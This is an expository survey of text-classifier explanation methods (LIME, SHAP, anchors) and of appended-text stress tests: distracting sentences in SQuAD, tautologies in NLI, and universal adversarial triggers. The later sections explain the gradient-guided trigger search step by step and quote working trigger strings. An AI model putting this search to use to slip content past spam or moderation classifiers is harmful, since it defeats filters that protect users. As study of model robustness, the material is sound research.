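# Universal Adversarial Triggers and Appended-Text Tests of Text Classifier Explanations

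## What do highlighted words claim about a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies use classifiers to separate spam product reviews from genuine ones, moderators use them to find toxic comments, and researchers use them to count positive and negative opinions. Many current classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and a person can't tell from those numbers why the model classified a particular review as positive. Explanation methods give people something easier to read by marking the words that supposedly mattered most to the decision, usually with colour. A highlighted word can look sensible even if it mattered little to the decision, so researchers have looked for ways to check these explanations.

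*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the review "This movie is not bad" as a worked example. A neural classifier splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to compute a score for each class. It then converts the scores into class probabilities that add up to one. If the output is 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, the prediction is "positive". The 0.9 measures how strongly the model favours that class, not how often it is right. Accuracy is the share of documents in a labelled test collection for which the prediction matches the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports 93.1% accuracy on SST2, a standard collection of short film-review sentences, for a classifier built on Google's language model BERT.

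High accuracy does not show which words a classifier relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. When they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the problem could not be detected from the test accuracy.

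### How a local explanation scores words

A local explanation concerns one prediction on one document. It usually gives each word a number, which is positive if the word supports the predicted class and negative if it counts against it. Methods differ in how they compute this number.

LIME, the method that the newsgroup study introduced, makes many copies of the document with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model.

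Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to model predictions under the name SHAP. A word's SHAP score is a weighted average of the change in the output when the word is added to each possible subset of the other words. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value. Each word in a five-word review has 16 subsets to average over, and for longer texts the method has to approximate.

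Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with small changes to a word's embedding. Some use the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. Others multiply the gradient by the embedding ("gradient times input"). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as a row of blank tokens, to the actual text.

Anchors work on a different principle. An anchor is a word, or a small set of words, that holds the prediction in place while the rest of the document changes at random. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, state the condition for a single word *w* at position *i* of a document *d*:

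$$\Pr_{x \sim \Delta_d}\left[f(x) = f(d) \mid (w,i) \in x\right] \geq \tau$$

Here *f* is the classifier, Δ_d is a procedure that randomly alters the document to produce versions *x*, and τ is a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95 in the original method. At that threshold, at least 95% of the altered versions that still have *w* in its place must receive the same prediction as the original document. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule gives no information about what the classifier will do.

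The definition doesn't specify what a random change is, and implementations differ. Ribeiro and colleagues describe swapping words for similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) report in *A Sea of Words* that the released code, by default, gives each remaining word a one-half chance of being replaced by a meaningless placeholder. Mor and colleagues use a language model to fill the gaps. Whether a word passes the threshold may therefore depend on the procedure. The condition itself is also weak when a classifier predicts "positive" for nearly every text, because random changes will seldom alter the prediction and almost any word will qualify as an anchor, even if it has no effect on the prediction.

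### From one document to a collection

A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole collection of documents. The relevant kind here is a ranked list of words for each class. Mor and colleagues build such lists by finding the anchors in every document and combining the counts. In their list for a classifier that detects spam among toy reviews, "Christmas" was one of the words that most favoured the spam class.

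An explanation of one prediction may not describe how the classifier treats other texts. A LIME explanation of "not bad" may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could take this to mean that "not" generally makes reviews positive, which is false for a review with "not good". Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in the LIME paper that features with a large influence around one document may have little influence overall, and vice versa. Anchors reduce this confusion because the rule applies only where all its words occur, but this also means that it covers fewer texts. In a restaurant review that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, the anchor consisted of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The prediction stayed the same in 97% of the altered versions that kept these words, but only 12% of the reviews in the collection contained all four.

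### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Highlights on "not" and "bad" are plausible because a human reader would have picked the same words. Highlights on "Posting" and "Host" are absurd as reasons for calling a message atheist, but they may be faithful, and they are more useful to someone looking for a fault in the classifier.

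Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They extend the point to experiments that measure whether explanations help people perform a task. A hypothetical system could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight would be false. A weaker version of this correlation could arise by accident in any real system.

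Jacovi and Goldberg say one can treat the highlights as claims about which parts of the input matter and test those claims, for instance by erasing the highlighted words and seeing whether the decision changes. They caution that such tests usually assume that each word contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse and that the phrase "not bad" plainly violates. They also expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. The sensible question is how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

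### Disagreement between methods

Such a check is needed because explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to one SST2 sentence and one BERT classifier and compared the scores of the token "eastwood". The length of the gradient gave it the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input the lowest, and integrated gradients a middling one. Their paper reports that LIME also gave it the lowest score, but *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post by two of the same researchers, describes its LIME score as mid-range.

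Part of this gap may be a matter of sign. A word that pushes hard against the prediction can have a long gradient and, at the same time, a strongly negative product of gradient and input. But a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain people's names with one class would still not know whether the sentence supports the suspicion. (Bastings and colleagues went on to plant artificial shortcuts in training data, so as to know which words the methods ought to find.)

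*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of explanations that disagreed. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. These samples are small, but newer measurements on a text classifier also show explanations disagreeing. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares the twenty tokens that each of five methods scored highest on a classifier of medical abstracts. The lists overlapped strongly for well-defined disease categories but much less for a vague general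 category, where the classifier also made the most mistakes and a reader would most want an explanation.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces some of the disagreement to choices built into each method that users rarely see: what it means for a word to be absent, what the prediction should be compared with, and which altered texts count as neighbours of the original. These choices can greatly change a word's score. Suppose that a classifier gives the review a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and that only "not" and "bad" affect the output. With both words removed the probability is 0.5, with only "not" present it is 0.4, and with only "bad" present it is 0.1. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of its effect when added before "not" (0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4) and when added after it (0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5), which is 0.05. Yet deleting "bad" from the full review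 lowers the probability by 0.5 and turns the prediction negative. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the average effect of adding the word and the second measures the effect of deleting it from the full review, and highlighting alone does not show which was used.

Explanation methods also have their own biases. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences of punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The classifiers performed at chance, but the explanations still consistently favoured certain positions or tokens. For one model, the plain gradient mostly picked tokens near the start of the sequence, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Kamp and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the model and to chance in its training. But different methods gave different patterns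 for the same trained model, so the methods must also contribute. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which is some reason to distrust an outlier. It is a weaker reason to trust a majority, since several methods could share an error.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a broad family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This can happen for moderately rich classes of models, but the theorem doesn't show that it happens for every classifier in use. The practical lesson is to decide first exactly what one wants to know about the model, because running it many times on suitable inputs can then work better than a complicated attribution method.

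### Three things that "relies on" can mean

"The classifier relies on this word" is ambiguous. It can mean that inserting the word into a text that lacks it can change the predicted class. It can mean that a given prediction would change without the word. Or it can mean that the word accounts for many of the classifier's predictions on ordinary text, which is probably how most readers of a ranked list understand it.

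*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it is easy to confuse different claims about highlighted words. A BERT classifier correctly and confidently labelled an Amazon review as negative, and LIME ranked "back", "the", "anything" and "through" among the most important words. When the researchers deleted some of these, the classifier called the review positive, although complaints such as "too slow" and "give up" were still there. This prediction therefore depended on words with no bearing on the reviewer's opinion. The researchers then inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review without altering its meaning, and the classifier's confident, correct prediction flipped. The words, at least as a group, could therefore also change a prediction when added to a review. Neither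 result shows how many Amazon reviews the classifier labels as it does because of these words.

Adding a word to a text can change the classifier's prediction even if the word explains few of the predictions in a collection. A review that contains "great", "wonderful" and "loved" may stay positive whichever one is removed, even if adding any one of them to a lukewarm review could make the prediction positive. A word that occurs in only one of ten thousand reviews might change the prediction for every text it is added to, but it can explain at most one prediction in that collection. A common word may not explain many predictions either. "Posting" appeared in more than a fifth of the newsgroup messages, but many of those messages contained other telltale words that might have been enough by themselves to produce the same prediction.

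The definition of an anchor concerns a word that stays in place while the text around it changes, so an anchor does not exactly match any of the three claims. Mor and colleagues used an appended-text test to check whether their highlighted words could change predictions in other documents. They wrote a short sentence around a highlighted word, added it to every document with the opposite label, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They then replaced the highlighted word with one of similar meaning or kind, repeated the measurement, and compared the two drops.

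## How did adding text to an input become a test of a model?

Mor and colleagues based their test on universal adversarial triggers, short word sequences that push a model towards one prediction whatever text they accompany. Adding text to an input and measuring the effect on the model is a little older. Two experiments, one on question answering in 2017 and one on sentence pairs in 2018, show most of the problems this method can have. The added text may change the right answer, so that a correct prediction is marked wrong. Accuracy may also fall simply because the input has become unusual, regardless of which words were added.

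### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the model has to find the run of words in the paragraph that answers it. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. The best system of the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that the small gap meant the systems could read. A model could get many questions right by finding the sentence with the most words from the question and picking out a name or date of the right kind.

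They tested this with what they called a concatenative adversary. An adversary here is a procedure that alters test examples to make a model fail. A concatenative adversary takes a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and the right answer *a*, and adds a new sentence *s* to the end of the paragraph:

$$(p,\ q,\ a) \;\longrightarrow\; (p + s,\ q,\ a)$$

The question and the answer *a* stay the same. The model's score on the altered examples is meaningful only if *a* is still correct, so *s* must meet the validity condition, which is that it must not contradict *a*. Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the paragraph gives the answer as Prague. If the added sentence placed Tesla in Chicago in 1880, "Chicago" would be a defensible answer. A sentence about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 has most of the same words but does not make "Chicago" defensible.

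Earlier researchers had altered images with noise too faint for people to see and counted a changed prediction as a failure. Jia and Liang were looking for the opposite fault, which they called overstability, where a model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a small change of wording has given them different meanings. They admitted that putting the added sentence at the end was somewhat arbitrary, but at the beginning it would displace the topic sentence, and in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

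Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. In this case it picks "Central Park".
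3. About fifty hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer. AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

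AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny ignores grammar and searches for a sequence of ten words. It starts with random common words. At each position in turn, it tries twenty common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected score. The search uses the probabilities the model gives to different answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question.

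Under AddSent, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Under AddOneSent, the average was 46.6, so about ten points of the AddSent drop came from choosing the sentence to suit the model. Jia and Liang ran AddAny on only four models, whose average fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When they limited the search to common words, without adding words from the question, the average fell only to 46.1. AddAny sequences were much less effective on models they did not target. Sequences built against one model reduced its score to 4.8 but left a model of a different design at 58.4.

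Jia and Liang also gave the altered paragraphs to people, because a sentence that misled everyone would reveal little about machines. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent and to 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of an example, and someone is likely to make a mistake in five attempts even if the added sentence is harmless. Jia and Liang also checked the validity condition by hand on a hundred examples where one of the models had failed. They found one violation, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and so had barely changed the question.

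The wrong answers are good evidence that the content of the added sentences caused the failures. When the four main models got a question wrong that they had previously answered correctly, 96.6% of their new answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were also more robust on short questions, where changing one word leaves the added sentence with few words in common with the question, as one would expect if the models match keywords.

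A text classifier's output may be only a class, such as positive or negative. If someone adds a sentence to a film review and the class changes, the output does not show which of the added words mattered, or whether any other sentence would have had the same effect.

### Tautologies in natural language inference

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to a classification task. In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is that possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history. The hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent" follows from it, so the label is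 entailment.

A distracting sentence of the kind that Jia and Liang used can easily change this label. For example, adding "and the country was once a monarchy" to the hypothesis changes the right label to neutral, because the premise doesn't mention a monarchy. An irrelevant remark in a SQuAD paragraph doesn't change the correct answer, because the answer is still there. But the premise must support everything in a hypothesis, including any new information.

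Naik and colleagues got round this by adding only tautologies, statements that are true in all circumstances. Joining a tautology (written ⊤) to a claim with "and" gives a claim that is true in exactly the same circumstances as before:

$$p \land \top \equiv p \qquad\qquad h \land \top \equiv h$$

The premise *p* therefore has the same relation to *h* ∧ ⊤ as to the hypothesis *h*, whether it entails *h*, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The label does not change, so adding ⊤ satisfies the validity condition by construction.

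The resulting sentences are odd, and people might read them differently from a logician. To check this, Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label pairs in which the hypothesis ended with "and true is true". The annotators' label matched the original 91% of the time, similar to the usual agreement on this kind of data.

For one test, they added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the development set of MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs. For another, they added "and false is not true", which contains a strong negation word. They suspected such words because they had examined a hundred errors by one of the best models, built by Nie and Bansal, and attributed 13% to words like "no" and "not". These words had led the model to predict contradiction wrongly.

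The Nie and Bansal model had an accuracy of 74.2% on the original pairs, 47.2% with "and true is true" added, and 39.5% with "and false is not true" added. Random guessing would give about 33%. The total drop of 34.7 percentage points is not strong evidence that the model depended on negation words, because the phrase without negation lowered accuracy by 27 points and the negated phrase lowered it by only 7.7 more.

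The split was different for CBOW, a much simpler model that adds up word embeddings and ignores word order. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% on the original pairs to 53.6% with the neutral phrase and 43.7% with the negated one, a drop of 9.9 points at each step. The negated phrase caused a larger additional drop for CBOW than for the Nie and Bansal model, although CBOW's smaller total drop (19.8 points against 34.7) would on its own suggest that it was less sensitive to negation. This may be partly because the Nie and Bansal model was already close to chance after the neutral phrase and had less room to fall.

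An accuracy drop after adding a phrase is therefore hard to interpret without the drop from a neutral phrase for comparison. The comparison must use the same model because the drop from a neutral phrase varied so much between models. In the other four models that Naik and colleagues tested, it ranged from 13 to 20 points and was always larger than the extra drop from negation.

The 7.7 points do not isolate the effect of "not", because the two phrases also differ in length and only one of them contains "false". A model that took "not" as a sign of contradiction should also have wrongly predicted contradiction more often, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models instead wrongly predicted neutral more often. Naik and colleagues suggest that the added words mattered mainly because they did not appear in the premise. The models treated shared words as a sign of entailment, and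 any extra words made the two texts less alike. The test of Mor and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it replaces only the highlighted word.

### What training on the added text changes

Both groups tried to fix the weakness by training models on altered examples. Jia and Liang retrained one of their models on paragraphs with added sentences from the first three steps of AddSent, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original fake answers.

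Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) on pairs with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy was then 68.9% with that phrase, nearly as high as on ordinary pairs, but 49.0% with "and green is not red". The Nie and Bansal model gained less, rising from 39.5% to 49.3% with the phrase used in training, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the model was trained on the added phrase.

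### Later models on the same tests

All these scores are for models from 2017 and 2018. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated both experiments with BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, three larger networks that were pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent on MultiNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data, with the drops in percentage points.

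| Model | Source | No addition | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Drop with neutral phrase | Further drop with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | Naik and colleagues | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 27.0 | 7.7 |
| CBOW | Naik and colleagues | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| BERT | Aspillaga and colleagues | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 3.9 |
| XLNet | Aspillaga and colleagues | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
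| RoBERTa | Aspillaga and colleagues | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 25.7 | 5.3 |

The newer models were far more accurate on ordinary pairs, yet adding four meaningless words still lowered their accuracy by 18 to 26 points. In a further experiment with XLNet, adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis lowered accuracy sharply, but as Aspillaga and colleagues repeated the phrase, accuracy rose again and was almost back to normal at five repetitions. This is evidence against the extra length as the cause of the drop. Adding the phrase to the premise made hardly any difference. The effect of a neutral phrase can therefore depend on its position and how often it occurs, so a fair comparison phrase has to match on both.

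Models continued to improve. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained nineteen models with up to 13 billion parameters for each task. Accuracy on MultiNLI reached 91.5% on ordinary pairs, 83.1% with the neutral phrase and 76.8% with the negated one. On SQuAD, the best F1 was 85.0 under AddOneSent and 84.1 under AddSent, about nine points below the same models' ordinary scores. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, nearly closed that gap by adding adversarial examples to the training data. Their model gave exactly the right answer to 89.89% of AddSent questions and 90.73% of ordinary ones. This does not show how the model would handle other kinds of added text, given what happened when Jia and Liang moved their sentence.

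Large language models can do these tasks from instructions alone, without special training. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with three worked examples. Its F1 score fell from 89.6 on ordinary SQuAD questions to 68.0 on a variant of AddSent. The score of a BERT model trained for the task fell much further, from 87.1 to 32.5.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 on MultiNLI pairs. Adding negated phrases to the end of the hypothesis reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. When the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. Unlike the models of 2018, GPT-4 predicted contradiction more often when the negated phrases were present, so the negation itself probably had some effect. Without the examples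 or the instruction, adding neutral phrases such as "red is red" reduced accuracy to 67.4%. But Yuan and colleagues repeated the neutral phrases five times and varied their position, so the difference between the two drops does not isolate the effect of negation.

One of their six negated phrases, "and history never change", isn't a tautology. When it is added to a hypothesis that follows from the premise, the premise no longer supports the whole hypothesis, so a model that stops predicting entailment is arguably right. Only about a sixth of the pairs received this phrase, and pairs labelled contradiction keep that label whatever is added, so the flaw can explain at most about 11 of the 31 points that GPT-4 lost.

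Yuan and colleagues also added the negated phrases to film-review sentences from SST2, which a model has only to classify as positive or negative. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 91.7% to 87.0%. The models in the study predicted "negative" more often, as one would expect if they associated negation words with bad reviews. Yuan and colleagues did not test a neutral phrase on these reviews, so it is unknown how much of even this small drop the negation caused.

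## How is a universal adversarial trigger found, and what does it do to a classifier?

Jia and Liang's AddAny procedure searched for a new sequence of words for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for universal adversarial triggers, which are sequences that had to work on any input from a dataset. Triggers matter for security because a person who wants to get a message past a spam filter could use one that somebody else had found, without any access to the filter. They also help people understand a model, because a sequence that misleads a classifier on most of a collection must exploit something the classifier does in general, rather than a peculiarity of one document.

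### What the search minimises

Suppose the aim is to make a classifier call positive film reviews negative. "Negative" is then the target label, and the search uses only positive reviews. It puts the trigger in front of each review (the end would also do) and measures the result with a loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. Wallace and colleagues use cross-entropy, which in this case is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The best trigger is the one with the lowest average loss:

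$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(\tilde{y},\, f(t;\, x_n)\big)$$

Here *t* is a possible trigger, *t*\* is the best one, and *x*_n is the *n*-th of the *N* positive reviews. The semicolon joins the two texts, *f* is the classifier, ỹ is the target label, and *L* is the loss.

Averaging the loss favours triggers that work on many reviews over triggers that work extremely well on a few. For example, if one trigger gives two positive reviews probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being negative, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.86. Another trigger gives both reviews a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. The search therefore selects the second trigger, which changes both predictions. But a low average doesn't require success on every review, and even strong triggers leave some predictions unchanged.

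### Replacing the words of the trigger

A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows about five trillion three-word triggers, far too many to try. Wallace and colleagues start from "the the the" and improve it step by step. They attach the current trigger to a batch of positive reviews and run the classifier. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch. The gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change to the embedding would raise the loss fastest. Moving the embedding in the opposite direction would lower the loss, but the result usually wouldn't correspond to any word.

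An earlier attack called HotFlip offered a way round this, by using the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one word for another. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it assumes the loss changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings. If a word *w* replaces the current word at position *i*, the predicted change in the loss is

$$\Delta_i(w) = g_i \cdot (e_w - e_i)$$

where *e*_i is the embedding of the current word, *e*_w is the embedding of the replacement, and *g*_i is the averaged gradient at that position. The search computes this dot product for every word in the vocabulary, and the rule is to choose the word with the most negative value.

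Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the current embedding is (0, 0), the averaged gradient is (1, −2), and there are three possible replacements.

| Embedding of the replacement | Dot product with the gradient | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (−1 × 1) + (1 × −2) | −3 |
| (2, 0) | (2 × 1) + (0 × −2) | +2 |
| (0, 1) | (0 × 1) + (1 × −2) | −2 |

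The rule chooses (−1, 1).

The predicted change can be badly wrong. If the classifier currently gives "negative" a probability of 0.22, the loss is about 1.5, and it can't fall by 3 because cross-entropy is never below zero. The rule also favours distant words. A replacement at (−4, 0) would score −4 and beat all three, although a straight-line estimate is less reliable over a longer distance. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the scores only to shortlist candidates. For film reviews, they take the twenty best-scoring words for each position, run the classifier with each one, and keep the word that gives the lowest actual loss. They found that testing several candidates greatly improved the triggers.

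To test all 17,000 words in each of three positions, the classifier would have to process the batch 51,000 times. Using the gradient to choose twenty candidates per position reduces this to about sixty times, plus once to compute the gradient. The search repeats these steps on new batches.

Choosing the best word for one position at a time can miss a good combination, so the method can also use beam search, which works through the trigger from left to right and keeps several partly revised triggers instead of one. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates for each position, it would compare 100 sequences per position and keep the best 5. Beam search helped considerably with question answering but hardly at all with classification, so Wallace and colleagues kept only the best sequence at each step when they searched for whole words to attack classifiers.

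They also started the search from different random words and ended with different triggers that had similar losses. A classifier can therefore have many effective triggers, so a word's absence from the one the search found is not evidence that the word has no effect on the classifier.

### Results on film reviews

The main target was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. It correctly classified 86.4% of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on the development set and measured their effect on the test set, so the reported figures are for reviews not used in the search.

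Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, the search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. In the attack on positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger. However, a longer string of odd words is easier to notice.

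The search could not use any word from a published list of sentiment words. Without this ban, it might have put "amazing" in front of negative reviews. A review that begins with "amazing" contains some praise, so a classifier that labels it positive may be correct. It would then be unclear whether the trigger met Jia and Liang's condition that added text must leave the right answer unchanged.

When Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) let the search use sentiment words in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, it found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. The gradient contributed little here, since drawing words at random and keeping the sequence with the best loss produced "pointless sooooo lifeless" and an accuracy of 11.3%. It is unsurprising that a sentiment classifier responds to "lifeless". Banning sentiment words makes the search harder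 but its results more informative, because the remaining words should have no bearing on whether the critic liked the film.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that used ELMo embeddings. ELMo computes a word's embedding from the surrounding text, so they had no fixed list of word embeddings to search and searched over characters instead. One invented four-character word lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

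### Results on sentence pairs

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, and put a single word in front of each hypothesis. They searched for words using the averaged gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They left a version of DA with ELMo embeddings (DA-ELMo) out of the search to see whether the words would affect it too. The table gives accuracy in percent for the strongest word they list against each kind of pair, meaning the word with the largest effect on DA-ELMo for contradiction pairs and on ESIM for the others.

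| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

The trigger word affects which wrong label DA assigns. With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. "Sad" lowered DA's accuracy on entailment pairs almost as much, but DA labelled 94.19% of them as neutral.

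These numbers are more dramatic than the film-review results but weaker evidence of a fault. "Nobody" in front of "A man is outdoors" has no clear meaning, and someone who took it as a denial could reasonably answer "contradiction". "Sad" may add information that the premise doesn't support, which would make "neutral" correct. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in fact-checking, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. It applied the same kind of search and found that the strongest triggers were often words such as "not" and "neither", which changed the claim so that the target label became correct.

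Entailment predictions also seem easy to disrupt. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeated the SNLI experiment and found that "sisters", chosen from a random sample of words, cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. The gradient search found "mars", which cut it to 0.1%. Naik and colleagues had already found that neutral phrases greatly reduced accuracy on this kind of task, so very low accuracy after adding text does not by itself show that the search has found a special word.

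In another of their results, adding the hand-picked word "spaghetti" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6% but raised it on contradiction pairs from 79.5% to 89.7%. A word that pushes predictions towards one class corrects some mistakes on examples that belong to that class. Over a whole dataset, these gains partly cancel the losses, so seeing the full effect of added text requires looking at the classes it pushes predictions away from.

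### Another search, and a test with random words

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) presented a similar attack at about the same time. The method moves a word's embedding along the gradient, then picks the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. In the two-number example, a step against the gradient leads from (0, 0) to (−1, 2), and the closest of the three replacements in direction is again (−1, 1). This method would not choose the distant word at (−4, 0). Wallace and colleagues tried a related approach, which took longer to settle on a trigger than their own.

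Behjati and colleagues tested LSTM classifiers on AG News, a collection of news articles in four equally large classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They mostly ran an untargeted version of the attack, which raises the loss for the correct label without specifying a wrong label to replace it. Adding the word "abandonware" to the start of every article lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. Two words lowered it to 30.1% and three to 25.4%. A classifier that put every article in the same class would be 25% accurate, and the most common prediction under attack was science and technology.

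When they did specify a target, some classes were much easier to reach than others. Three words aimed at science and technology cut accuracy to 26.8%, but three words aimed at sports left it at 69.2%. Behjati and colleagues suggest that science articles contain many technical words that are rare elsewhere. (Trigger words often have this kind of association with the target class in the training data.)

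The classifier's design also mattered. An LSTM that read the text in both directions still got 89.1% right with one added word, and one that averaged its outputs over the whole text got 87.9%. Three added words brought both below 30%. Testing with only one added word can therefore make a classifier look much more robust than it is.

When they added five randomly chosen words to the articles, accuracy fell by only about 5%, while five words from the search brought it down to 25.8%. Most of the drop therefore came from the particular words and very little from the extra text itself, unlike in the experiments of Naik and colleagues.

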